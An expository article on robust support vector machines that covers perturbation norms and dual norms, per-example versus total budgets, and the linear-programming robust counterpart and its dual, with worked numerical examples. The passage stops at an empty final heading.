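# Robust support vector machines under bounded feature perturbations, and their relation to norm regularisation

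## Linear classifiers, hinge loss and the ways a perturbation can be bounded

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples to sort things into two classes. It describes each example by a list of numbers, the features, and looks for a flat boundary that separates the two classes with a gap between them. A robust SVM assumes that each example might really lie, or might later move, anywhere within a stated distance of its recorded position, and looks for a boundary that works even for the worst of those positions.

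The robust SVM comes from robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that deals with decisions under uncertain data. Much of the interest in it comes from a result about the ordinary SVM, which already penalises the size of its coefficients. If the bound applies to the total size of the perturbations across all examples, protecting against the worst case adds exactly this penalty to the hinge loss. If the bound applies to each example separately, the result does not hold in that form, and some of the literature overlooks the difference.

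### The classifier and its loss

A linear classifier assigns an example x to the class sign(w·x + b), where w contains one weight per feature, b is a constant, and the two classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1.

A toy spam filter uses two features, the frequencies per hundred words of "cheap" and "meeting". Spam is class +1, the weights are w = (3, −4), and the bias is b = −1. A message with frequencies (2, 1) scores 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the filter classifies it as spam.

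The functional margin of example i is m_i = y_i(w·x_i + b), which is positive when the example is classified correctly. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − m_i). If the message above is spam, its margin is 1 and its loss is 0. A spam message at (1, 0.4) is also classified correctly, but its margin is only 0.4, so its loss is 0.6. A spam message at (1, 1) is misclassified, with a margin of −2 and a loss of 3.

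Each message can be drawn as a dot on a plane, with "cheap" on the horizontal axis and "meeting" on the vertical. The boundary is a straight line, and a parallel line runs along each side of it, where the score is +1 or −1. Dots beyond the parallel line on their own class's side have zero loss. Any other dot has a loss proportional to its distance from that line. *A Survey of Support Vector Machines with Uncertainties* (Wang and Pardalos, 2015) gives the width of the strip between the two parallel lines as 2/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. Smaller weights therefore make a wider strip, and in this example the width is 2/5.

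The original SVM looked for the widest strip with no dots in it, which exists only for separable data, i.e. data that some hyperplane classifies without error. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to data that no hyperplane separates. The standard soft-margin SVM solves

minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)

where C sets how much a violation costs relative to a wide strip. Work on robustness usually prefers a plain norm to a squared one:

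minimise c‖w‖ + Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i)

This is the norm-regularised SVM, where regularisation means the penalty c‖w‖. With the L2 norm, a nonzero w that solves one form also solves the other when c = ‖w‖₂/C. Regularisation becomes stronger as c increases or C decreases.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation δ is a vector of changes, one per feature, and the uncertainty set is the set of perturbations that the adversary may add. Most robust SVMs define the set with a norm, usually one of these:

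- L1, ‖δ‖₁: the absolute changes, summed over the features.
- L2, ‖δ‖₂: the square root of the summed squares, i.e. straight-line distance.
- L∞, ‖δ‖∞: the largest single absolute change.

Suppose there are 100 features and the bound is 1. Under L1, the adversary can change one feature by 1 or all of them by 0.01 each. Under L2, it can change one feature by 1 or all of them by 0.1 each, for a total change of 10. Under L∞, it can change all of them by 1 at once. The same bound therefore describes a far weaker adversary under L1 than under L∞, so radii from papers that use different norms are not directly comparable. With two features, the allowed perturbations around each point form a diamond (L1), a disc (L2) or a square (L∞).

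Which shape is right depends on who or what does the perturbing. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, call L1 attacks sparse and L2 attacks dense. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, since too much obfuscation makes the message unreadable. Somebody tampering with an image may prefer to nudge many pixels slightly, which looks like a faint blur, where a few large changes would look like specks of salt and pepper. (Strictly, the L1 norm counts changed words only if each feature is 0 or 1 for a word's absence or presence. With raw frequencies it measures the summed change.)

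An L∞ bound (a box) suits an instrument with a stated tolerance on every channel, where each reading may be off by up to 0.1 regardless of the others. If some channels are noisier than others, or their errors tend to occur together, an ellipsoid describes the errors better. *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes for large robust nonlinear SVM classifiers* (2017) presents the box, the sphere and the ellipsoid as alternatives for the same model.

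Dual norms appear often in this subject because a perturbation δ changes a linear classifier's score by exactly w·δ. The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. For the toy filter's w = (3, −4), if the absolute changes may sum to at most 1, an adversary does best by changing only "meeting", and w·δ reaches 4, the L∞ norm of w. If each feature may change by up to 1, w·δ reaches 7, the L1 norm. Under an L2 bound of 1, it reaches 5, the L2 norm. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is dual to itself. An adversary limited to perturbations of norm at most ρ can therefore lower a functional margin by up to ρ times the dual norm of w.

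The penalty on w can use any of these norms too. Demontis and colleagues compare the standard L2 version with the 1-norm SVM, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero, and the infinity-norm SVM, which tends to make the weights more equal in magnitude.

### The min-max problem

Robust training puts the adversary inside the training problem:

minimise over w, b the maximum over δ in the uncertainty set of Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i(w·(x_i + δ_i) + b))

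often with a penalty on w as well. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, write x_i − δ_i, but for a set that is symmetric about zero the sign makes no difference. The adversary moves the features and leaves the labels alone.

The trainer chooses w and b first. The adversary, who knows both, then picks the most harmful perturbation in the set. If the order were reversed, the trainer could fit an ordinary SVM to the perturbed points. That would never give a higher loss than the min-max problem and would often give a lower one, but in practice nobody sees the perturbed points before choosing. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, gave reasons why a decision has to come before exact data, and two of them also apply to classifiers. The data may not exist yet when someone has to decide, or they may exist but nobody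 can measure them exactly.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski illustrate the benefit of worst-case design with an example from structural engineering. They took the stiffest cantilever for a given load and volume of material, and scaled its compliance (the energy it stores under load, lower being stiffer) to 1. Stray forces a tenth the size of that load could raise the compliance above 3,360. A design that allowed for stray forces had a compliance of at most 1.003 under them and 1.0024 under the intended load, only 0.24% more than the original design. The example is favourable, and a structure must not fail even once, whereas occasional mistakes are tolerable in a classifier. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski grant that worst-case design may look too conservative in such cases, but think it is still worth trying.

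A solver cannot handle the min-max problem directly, because the inner maximum ranges over infinitely many perturbations. The robust counterpart is an ordinary optimisation problem that has the same solutions but no inner maximum. For linear SVMs, it is usually one of two kinds of convex program, a linear program (LP) or a second-order cone program (SOCP). An LP minimises a linear function under linear constraints; the 1-norm and infinity-norm SVMs are LPs even without perturbations. An SOCP also allows constraints that bound a Euclidean norm by a linear expression, such as ‖Ax + d‖₂ ≤ e·x + f.

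Standard software solves both linear programs (LPs) and second-order cone programs (SOCPs). *Second-Order Cone Program*, a documentation page for the optimisation package CVXR, shows how an LP can become an SOCP. If the constraint a·x ≤ b must hold for every coefficient vector within Euclidean distance 1 of a, it becomes a·x + ‖x‖₂ ≤ b, which is a second-order cone constraint.

### Noisy records and manipulated inputs

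People train classifiers this way for two rather different reasons, and the same formula serves both.

The perturbation can represent noise in the training data. Maggioni and Spinelli (2023), in *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine*, point to measurement errors during data collection and to random perturbations. Here x_i is the recorded value, the true value is somewhere nearby, and the robust classifier has a guaranteed loss on the true training points wherever they are within the set. The shape of the set is then an empirical matter. For example, Xu and colleagues note that practitioners often rescale features to have similar variance, which from the robust point of view amounts to assuming that the noise is ellipsoidal in the original units. A worst-case model of noise is still pessimistic, because measurement errors are not chosen to maximise the loss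 for a particular w.

The other reason is manipulation at test time by a human adversary. Spam is the standard example. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes spammers who misspell "cheap" as "che@p" to get past a filter, and measures their effort by the number of words changed. The spammers don't alter the training data. The trainer perturbs the training points to represent future messages, assuming that test examples look like perturbed copies of training examples.

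The min-max problem fits spam filtering imperfectly because it lets the adversary alter legitimate messages as well as spam. Spammers alter only spam, as Demontis and colleagues note of evasion attacks generally. A norm ball also allows a feature to increase as much as it decreases, but real changes can be easier in one direction. In Demontis and colleagues' experiments on malicious PDF files, an attacker could easily add keywords but could not easily remove them without breaking the file.

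Security researchers distinguish evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that training produces a faulty classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. In its noisy-data reading, the min-max problem covers poisoning that only shifts the features of existing examples by a bounded amount, but not poisoning that inserts new examples or relabels old ones.

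### One budget per example, or one for all of them

A norm limits the perturbation of one example. It remains to decide what happens across examples, and the theory depends heavily on the answer.

With a per-example budget ρ, each perturbation δ_i has norm at most ρ, and the adversary can move every example by ρ at once. With a total budget c, the norms of all the δ_i sum to at most c, so moving one example further reduces how far the others can move. For 1,000 messages, a per-example budget of 0.1 allows a combined movement of 100, while a total budget of 0.1 allows one message to move by 0.1, or all of them by 0.0001 each.

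Xu and colleagues object that per-example sets allow worst-case perturbations of many examples at once, which makes the solutions overly conservative. This objection is reasonable for noise, which is unlikely to be at its worst in many examples at once unless something correlates it across them. It is less convincing for spam, where thousands of senders can each edit their own messages without using up anyone else's budget. The comparison also depends on the budget sizes. In the example above, a total budget of 100 permits everything that the per-example budget permits, and also lets the adversary move a single message by 100.

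The perturbation radius can differ between training points. *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022) gives each point its own radius, and treats finding the right radius as one of the main difficulties of the approach.

The vocabulary is treacherous here. "L1-bounded" ought to mean that the absolute changes to one example's features add up to at most ρ, and an L1-bounded perturbation means that and nothing else below. But a total budget is also a sum, taken over examples, whatever norm measures each one:

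| | Each perturbation in L1 | Each perturbation in L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Per-example budget | ‖δ_i‖₁ ≤ ρ for every i | ‖δ_i‖₂ ≤ ρ for every i |
| Total budget | ‖δ_1‖₁ + … + ‖δ_n‖₁ ≤ c | ‖δ_1‖₂ + … + ‖δ_n‖₂ ≤ c |

Demontis and colleagues define their uncertainty set by a sum over examples, as in the bottom row, but a reader could easily take their typical cases, "ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls", for the top row. "Box" is also ambiguous. In *Feature uncertainty bounding schemes*, a box is an L∞ bound on one example, while Xu and colleagues use "box-type" for any set that bounds each example separately, even if every bound is a sphere.

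The two budgets can lead to different classifiers, and the exact equivalence with the norm-regularised SVM holds for the total budget, not the per-example one. Recent papers still blur this distinction. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, use per-example L2 balls and credit the model to Xu and colleagues, who had attributed such sets to earlier work and proposed an alternative.

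*An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) cites the equivalence in general terms, drops the penalty on w, and then perturbs each example separately. On a wine-quality data set, increasing the uncertainty changed the test accuracy in much the same way as lowering C in the ordinary SVM. This is unsurprising because both changes tend to shrink the weights, but the equivalence theorem does not cover that experiment.

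### Other things called "robust SVM"

"Robust SVM" can also refer to methods for handling wrong labels and outliers. The problem there is that the hinge loss grows without limit, so one mislabelled example far from the boundary can pull the boundary towards it. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (Choi, Cepeda and colleagues, 2025) surveys the remedies, including the ramp loss, which stops growing past a certain point, and the 0–1 loss, which gives every violation the same penalty.

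These losses are not convex, and minimising them takes a lot of computation. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Brooks in which a solver finished only 39% of 1,425 problem instances. On the rest, the average gap between the best solution found and the proven bound was still over 70% after ten minutes. Feature-robust training keeps the problem convex, but it does not specifically address flipped labels, because its uncertainty set contains no labels.

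Robustness has another meaning in statistics. As Xu and colleagues explain, robust statistics studies how much a given method's output changes when a tiny share of the data comes from another distribution. Christmann and Steinwart showed in 2004 that many kernel classifiers, including the ordinary SVM, are robust in this sense, even though their training problems include no adversary.

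## Solving for the worst perturbation of one example

When each example has its own perturbation budget, the largest total loss is the sum of the largest individual losses, so the trainer can find the worst perturbation of each example separately. For a linear classifier, that perturbation and the resulting loss have exact formulas.

### The robust hinge loss

A perturbation δ_i changes the functional margin of example i from m_i to m_i + y_i w·δ_i, so the adversary's problem is

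maximise max(0, 1 − m_i − y_i w·δ_i) over all δ_i with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ρ

The function max(0, t) never decreases as t increases. Whichever δ_i makes 1 − m_i − y_i w·δ_i largest therefore also makes the hinge loss largest, so the maximum over δ_i can move inside the hinge, as Nguyen and colleagues do in their proof for L2 balls. Only the term −y_i w·δ_i depends on the perturbation, and it is linear. A norm ball that contains δ also contains −δ, so the label makes no difference to the maximum, which is ρ times the dual norm of w. The robust loss is

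max(0, 1 − m_i + ρ‖w‖_dual)

The argument requires only that the hinge loss never rises when the margin rises. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for the logistic loss, where the margin again falls by ρ‖w‖_dual. The squared loss (1 − m_i)², by contrast, also penalises margins above 1, so if an example has a margin of 3, the adversary does most harm by raising it further. The worst loss is (|1 − m_i| + ρ‖w‖_dual)².

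The robust loss is also convex in w and b, because the margin is linear in them, every norm is convex, and a non-decreasing convex function of a convex function is convex. Nguyen and colleagues add the usual ½‖w‖₂² and show that the resulting objective is strongly convex, so exactly one w minimises it.

Because the norm is inside the hinge, an example whose margin is at least 1 + ρ‖w‖_dual adds nothing to the loss. Nguyen and colleagues use this to speed up training by identifying examples whose entire ball must lie on one side of the line where the margin is 1, and removing them from the problem early. They could not directly reuse the screening methods for ordinary SVMs, which assume that the loss depends on w only through the examples' scores.

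They leave out the bias b because one can add a constant feature to every example and treat b as its weight. In the ordinary SVM, the only effect is that the penalty also covers b. In the robust SVM, however, a ball around the extended example also lets the adversary change the constant feature, so the margin falls by ρ times the length of (w, b) instead of ρ times the length of w. To avoid this, the uncertainty set must keep the constant feature fixed.

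### The worst perturbation under each norm

Under an L1 bound, each unit of change to feature j lowers the margin by at most |w_j|, so the adversary applies the whole perturbation ρ to the feature with the largest |w_j|. Under an L∞ bound, each feature can change by up to ρ independently, so the adversary shifts every feature by ρ, against the sign of its weight for a positive example and with it for a negative one. Under an L2 bound, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is largest when δ is parallel to w, so the adversary moves the example straight towards the hyperplane, along −y_i w.

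These are special cases of a rule for every p-norm with p > 1. *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens* (2025) gives the dual norm as the q-norm with q = p/(p − 1), in a set of rules meant as a prompt for a language model. The size of the worst change to feature j is then proportional to |w_j|^(q−1), which is |w_j| when p = 2. As p grows, the exponent approaches 0 and the changes become equal in size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the change becomes concentrated on the feature with the largest weight in absolute value.

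Consider a positive example with w = (3, −1, 0.5) and a margin of 1.5, so that its ordinary hinge loss is 0. With ρ = 0.2, the results are:

| Norm of the bound | Worst perturbation | Fall in margin | Robust loss | Distance to the hyperplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | (−0.187, 0.062, −0.031) | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| L∞ | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

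The three adversaries lower the margin by fairly similar amounts because one weight dominates. If 10,000 features all had weights of the same size, the L2 adversary would lower the margin 100 times as much as the L1 adversary, and the L∞ adversary 10,000 times as much.

The worst perturbation is not always unique. If two features tie for the largest weight, the L1 adversary can split the budget between them in any proportion. If a feature has zero weight, it doesn't matter what the L∞ adversary does to it. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) covers the second case by writing the perturbed point as x_i − c·s, where c is the radius and s is a subgradient of ‖w‖₁. This means that s has the entry +1 or −1, the sign of the weight, wherever the weight is nonzero, and any number between −1 and 1 elsewhere. (The formula has no label in it because the sign of y_i is already part of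 x_i.)

None of these perturbations depends on the example's position, so if every example has the same perturbation radius, the adversary can maximise the loss by shifting all the positive examples by one vector and all the negative ones by its opposite.

### From functional margin to distance

The last column of the table comes from dividing the margin by the dual norm. A functional margin is not a distance: doubling w and b doubles every margin but leaves the hyperplane where it was. The dual norm converts one into the other. The worst perturbation of size r lowers the margin by r‖w‖_dual, so the smallest perturbation that brings a correctly classified example to the hyperplane has size

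m_i / ‖w‖_dual

This is the distance from the example to the hyperplane, measured in the same norm as the perturbation. In the worked example, all three distances exceed 0.2, so none of the adversaries can change the predicted class, though all three cause some loss. For zero loss, the margin must stay at least 1 after the perturbation, so the example must lie at least ρ beyond the line where the margin is 1. Here that line is only 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17 away in L1 distance.

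The same conversion gives the width of the strip between the two parallel lines. The score changes by 2 from one line to the other, so the width is 2/‖w‖₂ in Euclidean distance and 2/‖w‖∞ in L1 distance.

### Other uncertainty sets

The derivation barely used the norm. For any bounded set U, define the support function

h(v) = the largest value of v·δ over all δ in U

The worst fall in the margin of example i is h(−y_i w), where h is the support function of U, so the robust loss is max(0, 1 − m_i + h(−y_i w)). For a norm ball of radius ρ, h is ρ times the dual norm. For a box in which feature j can change by up to d_j, h(w) = Σ_j d_j|w_j|. For an ellipsoid, h is the Euclidean norm of a transformed w. Because h is a maximum of linear functions, it is convex whatever the shape of U. El Ghaoui (2013), in *Robust and Sparse Optimization*, notes that replacing U by its convex hull (the smallest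 convex set that contains it) changes nothing.

Xu and colleagues require their basic set to be symmetric in the sense that h(w) = h(−w). Balls and ellipsoids centred at zero satisfy this, but an arbitrary polytope may not. The formula for one example doesn't need symmetry. Without it, the worst perturbation reduces the margin by h(−w) for a positive example and by h(w) for a negative one. The two classes can also have different perturbation sets. For a spam filter, the trainer can set the radius to zero for legitimate messages and keep the formula for spam.

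How hard the training problem becomes depends on how easily one can write down h. If U is the convex hull of a short list of scenarios, h is just the largest of v·δ over the list. More often U comes as a list of linear inequalities, Fδ ≤ g, and h has no explicit formula. Linear programming duality then helps. It pairs a linear maximisation with a linear minimisation that has the same optimal value:

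max { v·δ : Fδ ≤ g } = min { g·λ : Fᵀλ = v, λ ≥ 0 }

The training problem has to guarantee that no δ in the set lowers the margin by more than some amount. Using the maximum would require checking every δ, whereas with the equivalent minimum a single λ that achieves the amount is enough. The solver can therefore choose λ along with w and b, and the problem no longer contains a maximisation over δ. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models*, derive the counterparts for box, budget and general polyhedral sets this way. *Robust Path Recommendations During Public Transit Disruptions Under Demand Uncertainty* (2022) applies the same identity outside classification, to uncertain numbers of passengers. Sets with curved boundaries need a different duality theorem. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015)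 uses conic duality for sets that cones describe and Fenchel duality for general convex constraints.

### At most Γ features change

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced a set in 2004 that lies between the L1 and L∞ balls. In its simplest form, at most Γ features change, each by at most ρ. The adversary picks the Γ features with the largest |w_j| and shifts each by ρ, so the margin falls by ρ times the sum of the Γ largest absolute weights. In the example above, the margin falls by 0.6 when Γ = 1, as with the L1 ball, by 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8 when Γ = 2, and by 0.9 when Γ = 3, as with the L∞ ball. If the features have different limits d_j, the adversary ranks them by d_j|w_j| instead. Robust optimisation researchers call Γ a budget of uncertainty, but it limits how many features of one example can change and is separate from the total budget across examples.

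Choosing which features to change is a combinatorial problem, and the set of allowed perturbations is not convex. With Γ = 1, for example, the adversary may change the first feature or the second, but the halfway point between those two perturbations changes both. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) explain in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* that a convex relaxation still gives the exact answer. The relaxed set requires |δ_j| ≤ ρ for every feature and Σ_j|δ_j| ≤ Γρ, so it is the intersection of an L∞ ball and an L1 ball. A linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of this set, and when Γ is a whole number, every corner changes exactly Γ features by the full ρ.

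The relaxed set is itself a norm ball, so the original formula applies. *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning* (2017) identifies its dual as the largest-k norm, which also allows fractional values: with Γ = 1.5, the adversary shifts the first feature fully and the second by half, and the margin falls by 0.2 × (3 + 0.5) = 0.7. A solver does not need to sort the weights. By LP duality, the fall in the margin equals

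the minimum over z ≥ 0 of Γz + Σ_j max(0, ρ|w_j| − z)

For Γ = 2, setting z = 0.2 gives 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, as before. Here z is the value assigned to being allowed to change one more feature, and the sum adds up the amounts by which the adversary's gains from individual features exceed z.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested a version of this set on choosing a portfolio of 10 assets from 300 past monthly returns. Each return could fall below its estimate but not exceed it, and Γ limited the total shortfall. The portfolios were usually too cautious when the historical returns held exactly. When the researchers randomly altered the returns by up to 2%, these portfolios performed almost as before, and at least one robust portfolio always beat the exact solution to the original problem. A single random trial in finance is weak evidence about classifiers, but it suggests that the set gives up some performance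 on accurate data for stability on inaccurate data.

### Features with a limited range

Many features have a limited range. For example, pixel intensities may run from 0 to 1, and word frequencies cannot be negative. A norm ball around an example with such features can include points that cannot exist, so the dual-norm formula can overestimate the harm. The formula still gives an upper bound, because the ball contains every possible perturbation.

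Suppose that all three features must stay in [0, 1] and that the example is at (0.1, 0.6, 0.5), with b = 1.55 so that the margin is again 1.5. The L1 adversary can now lower the first feature by only 0.1 instead of 0.2, which reduces the margin by 0.3. It uses the remaining 0.1 of its budget to raise the second feature, which reduces the margin by another 0.1. The margin falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the robust loss is 0 instead of 0.1. Under the L∞ bound, the adversary can again lower the first feature by only 0.1, and the margin falls by 0.6 instead of 0.9.

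The worst perturbation now depends on where the example is, and no single norm of w can describe it for all examples. LP duality still handles the L1 and L∞ cases because the range adds only linear inequalities. Let l_j be how far feature j can fall and u_j how far it can rise. For a positive example under an L1 bound, the fall in the margin is

the minimum over z ≥ 0 of ρz + Σ_j [ l_j max(0, w_j − z) + u_j max(0, −w_j − z) ]

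With z = 1, the example gives 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. For a negative example, −w replaces w. This formulation is larger than the norm formula, which uses one quantity, ‖w‖_dual, for the whole data set. Here each example has its own z and up to two auxiliary variables per feature, so 1,000 messages and 10,000 words could add 20 million variables.

An example whose features all lie at least ρ from both ends of the range needs none of this, because the limits never bind. Images with few very dark or very bright pixels come close to meeting this condition. The limits matter more for text, because most words do not occur in most messages, so most frequencies are already 0 and cannot fall. Under an L2 bound, the set of allowed perturbations has both flat and curved sides, so conic duality replaces LP duality and the problem becomes a second-order cone program (SOCP).

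### Changes in one direction only

If features can only increase, as is roughly true of the keywords in Demontis and colleagues' PDF files, an attacker can lower a positive example's margin only by raising features with negative weights. With w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ρ = 0.2, the best attack raises the second feature, and the margin falls by 0.2 under all three norms. For a negative example with the same weights, raising the first or third feature lowers the margin, by up to 0.6 under L1 and 0.7 under L∞.

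For a positive example, the fall is ρ times the largest value of max(0, −w_j) under L1, and ρ times the sum of these values under L∞. Neither is a norm, because changing the sign of w changes the result. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a work on structural strength, gives a similar formula for a one-sided Γ set and calls it a dual norm, which is imprecise for the same reason. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) treats the one-sided set as a separate type, for quantities such as travel times that cannot be negative.

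Using a one-sided perturbation set changes which weights the classifier learns. If only malicious files change, and only by gaining keywords, a large positive weight on a keyword typical of malicious files does not make the classifier less robust. A symmetric norm ball would still penalise that weight, because it also allows keywords to be removed. LP duality covers one-sided changes under L1 and L∞ bounds as a special case of the range limits with l_j = 0.

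### Discrete features

A feature that records whether a word is present can only flip between 0 and 1. If the adversary may flip at most k features, El Ghaoui shows that changes of −1, 0 or 1 lead to the same kind of norm as the Bertsimas–Sim set, but remarks that allowing only flips that leave the feature at 0 or 1 would be more realistic. The difference can be large. For a positive example at (0, 0, 1), again with w = (3, −1, 0.5), the norm formula for one flip lowers the margin by 3, which would require the first feature to drop from 0 to −1. The worst possible flip adds the second word and lowers the margin by only 1.

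Here too the relaxation is exact. It lets each feature flip by a fraction between 0 and 1, with the fractions summing to at most k. The corners of this set are the allowed combinations of whole flips, so a linear program finds the true worst case and LP duality applies.

The linear relaxation stops being exact when some flips use up more of the attacker's limit than others. Suppose a spammer can alter at most 10 characters. Disguising one word takes 6 characters and lowers the margin by 0.7, and disguising either of two others takes 5 and lowers it by 0.5. The best real attack disguises the other two words and lowers the margin by 1.0. The linear program disguises the first word and four fifths of another, which lowers it by 1.1. Finding the best real attack is a knapsack problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. The relaxed value is still an upper bound on the fall in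 margin, so the trainer can use it safely and accept some extra pessimism. Optimising over the convex hull of the real attacks would give exactly 1.0, but describing such a hull can take an enormous number of inequalities when there are many features.

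## L1-bounded perturbations and the linear program

An L1-bounded perturbation of size ρ lowers the margin by up to ρ‖w‖∞, a term that linear inequalities can express exactly. Robust training against such perturbations is therefore a linear program (LP) not much larger than the LP for the plain hinge loss.

### The program

With n examples, d features and a budget ρ_i for example i, the robust counterpart is

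minimise Σ_i ξ_i + λt over w, b, t and ξ, subject to

- y_i(w·x_i + b) − ρ_i t ≥ 1 − ξ_i for every example i
- −t ≤ w_j ≤ t for every feature j
- ξ_i ≥ 0 for every example i

Here w and b define the classifier, and ξ_i is the robust hinge loss of example i. The constraints require ξ_i to be at least 0 and at least 1 − m_i + ρ_i t, and the minimisation makes it equal to the larger of the two. The variable t stands for ‖w‖∞. The term λt, with λ ≥ 0, is an optional penalty on the weights.

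The constraints only force t to be at least ‖w‖∞. But lowering t to ‖w‖∞ keeps every constraint satisfied and never raises the objective, so some optimal solution has t = ‖w‖∞. If λ is positive, every optimal solution does. If λ = 0, an optimal solution can have t > ‖w‖∞, but only when the larger t does not raise the objective, as when every example exceeds the required margin and the total loss is zero.

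The program has d + n + 2 variables, n margin constraints, 2d bounds on the weights and n sign constraints on the losses. For 1,000 messages and 10,000 words, that makes 11,002 variables and 22,000 constraints. Minimising the hinge loss with no adversary and no penalty takes 11,001 variables and 2,000 constraints, so robustness adds two simple bounds per word and one variable overall.

Wang and Pardalos give the same program with the objective ½‖w‖∞ + C Σ_i ξ_i, which corresponds to λ = 1/(2C). They replace the usual ½‖w‖₂² with a norm that suits the perturbation. Keeping ½‖w‖₂² with the same constraints gives a quadratic program (QP) instead.

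### The dual problem

Every LP has a dual, which here gives lower bounds on the loss that any classifier can achieve. Take λ = 0 first. Choose a number α_i between 0 and 1 for each example, such that Σ_i α_i y_i = 0. Multiply the margin constraint of example i by α_i and add up the results. The bias b cancels, and with v = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i the sum is

Σ_i α_i ξ_i ≥ Σ_i α_i + t Σ_i α_i ρ_i − w·v

The left side is at most Σ_i ξ_i, because no α_i exceeds 1. On the right, w·v is at most t‖v‖₁, because no weight exceeds t in absolute value. Therefore

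Σ_i ξ_i ≥ Σ_i α_i + t(Σ_i α_i ρ_i − ‖v‖₁)

If ‖v‖₁ ≤ Σ_i α_i ρ_i, the last term cannot be negative, and no classifier has a total robust loss below Σ_i α_i. The dual problem is to find the best bound of this kind:

maximise Σ_i α_i subject to

- 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1 for every example i
- Σ_i α_i y_i = 0
- ‖Σ_i α_i y_i x_i‖₁ ≤ Σ_i α_i ρ_i

By LP duality, the best bound equals the smallest achievable loss. Adding a penalty λt to the objective changes the right side of the last constraint to λ + Σ_i α_i ρ_i.

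At the optimum, α_i is 0 for examples whose margin exceeds 1 + ρ_i t and 1 for examples with a positive loss. α_i can lie strictly between 0 and 1 only if the margin is exactly 1 + ρ_i t. Dedieu and Mazumder (2019), in *Solving large-scale L1-regularized SVMs and cousins*, derive a closely related dual for SVMs that penalise the largest absolute weight in each group of features. If all features are in one group, their dual is the one above with ρ_i = 0 for every i and λ > 0.

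### Convex hulls and the size of the budget

The dual has a simple geometric meaning when all examples have the same budget ρ and λ = 0. Suppose some α satisfies the constraints and is not all zeros. Since Σ_i α_i y_i = 0, the α_i of the positive examples and those of the negative examples have the same sum, A. Dividing by A turns them into weighted averages: a point p in the convex hull of the positive examples, and a point q in the convex hull of the negative ones. The norm constraint then reads A‖p − q‖₁ ≤ 2Aρ, or

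‖p − q‖₁ ≤ 2ρ

A nonzero α therefore exists exactly when the L1 distance between the two hulls is at most 2ρ. The robust loss can be zero exactly when this distance is greater than 2ρ.

If the convex hulls of the two classes are exactly 2ρ apart in L1 distance, the loss is still positive. The adversary can make the hulls touch by shifting all the positive examples by one vector of L1 length ρ and all the negative examples by its opposite. No classifier can then have zero loss, because it would have to give the point of contact a score that is both at least 1 and at most −1.

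In that case, any nonzero α can be scaled up until its largest entry is 1, and each class then contributes at least 1 to the sum. As the budget ρ grows, the minimum loss therefore stays at zero until ρ reaches half the distance between the hulls, and then jumps to at least 2.

When the budgets differ, the same argument applies with a diamond of radius ρ_i around each example x_i. The loss can be zero exactly when the convex hull of the positive diamonds does not intersect the convex hull of the negative ones.

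Real classes often overlap even without perturbations. Faccini, Maggioni and Potra (2021) design their models for this case in *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Linear Support Vector Machine*. When classes overlap, the optimal classifier can have w = 0, in which case it assigns every example to the same class or has no preference. Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, shows when this happens for the LP with no adversary and no penalty. If the smaller class has k examples, w = 0 gives a loss of 2k. This loss is optimal whenever the examples in the larger class can be given weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k and make their weighted sum equal to the sum of the examples in the smaller class. This condition holds if the two class means are equal.

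The dual extends this result to robust training. Let α_i = 1 for each of the k examples in the smaller class, and let the examples in the larger class have equal values that add up to k. This α satisfies the constraints if the class means are within L1 distance 2ρ of each other, in which case no classifier has a loss below 2k. If the means are strictly closer than 2ρ, w = 0 is the only solution. Half the L1 distance between the class means is therefore an upper limit on the useful budget, and a trainer can compute it before solving the linear program.

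Mangasarian's first example is the exclusive-or problem, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) in one class and (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the other. The class means coincide, and w = 0 has a loss of 4, as does w = (−2, −2), which misclassifies only one of the four points. Any positive budget breaks this tie because the adversary can increase the loss of the second classifier but not the first, so w = 0 becomes the only solution.

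His second example has a single feature, with one class at 1 and 2 and the other at −1, 0 and 4. Here w = 0 is the only solution even without an adversary. To fix this, Mangasarian divides the loss of each class by the number of examples in it. The dual of the robust program then implies that w = 0 is optimal exactly when the class means are within 2ρ of each other. The means in this example are 1.5 and 1, so any ρ below 0.25 leaves a useful classifier.

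### Two points and three norms

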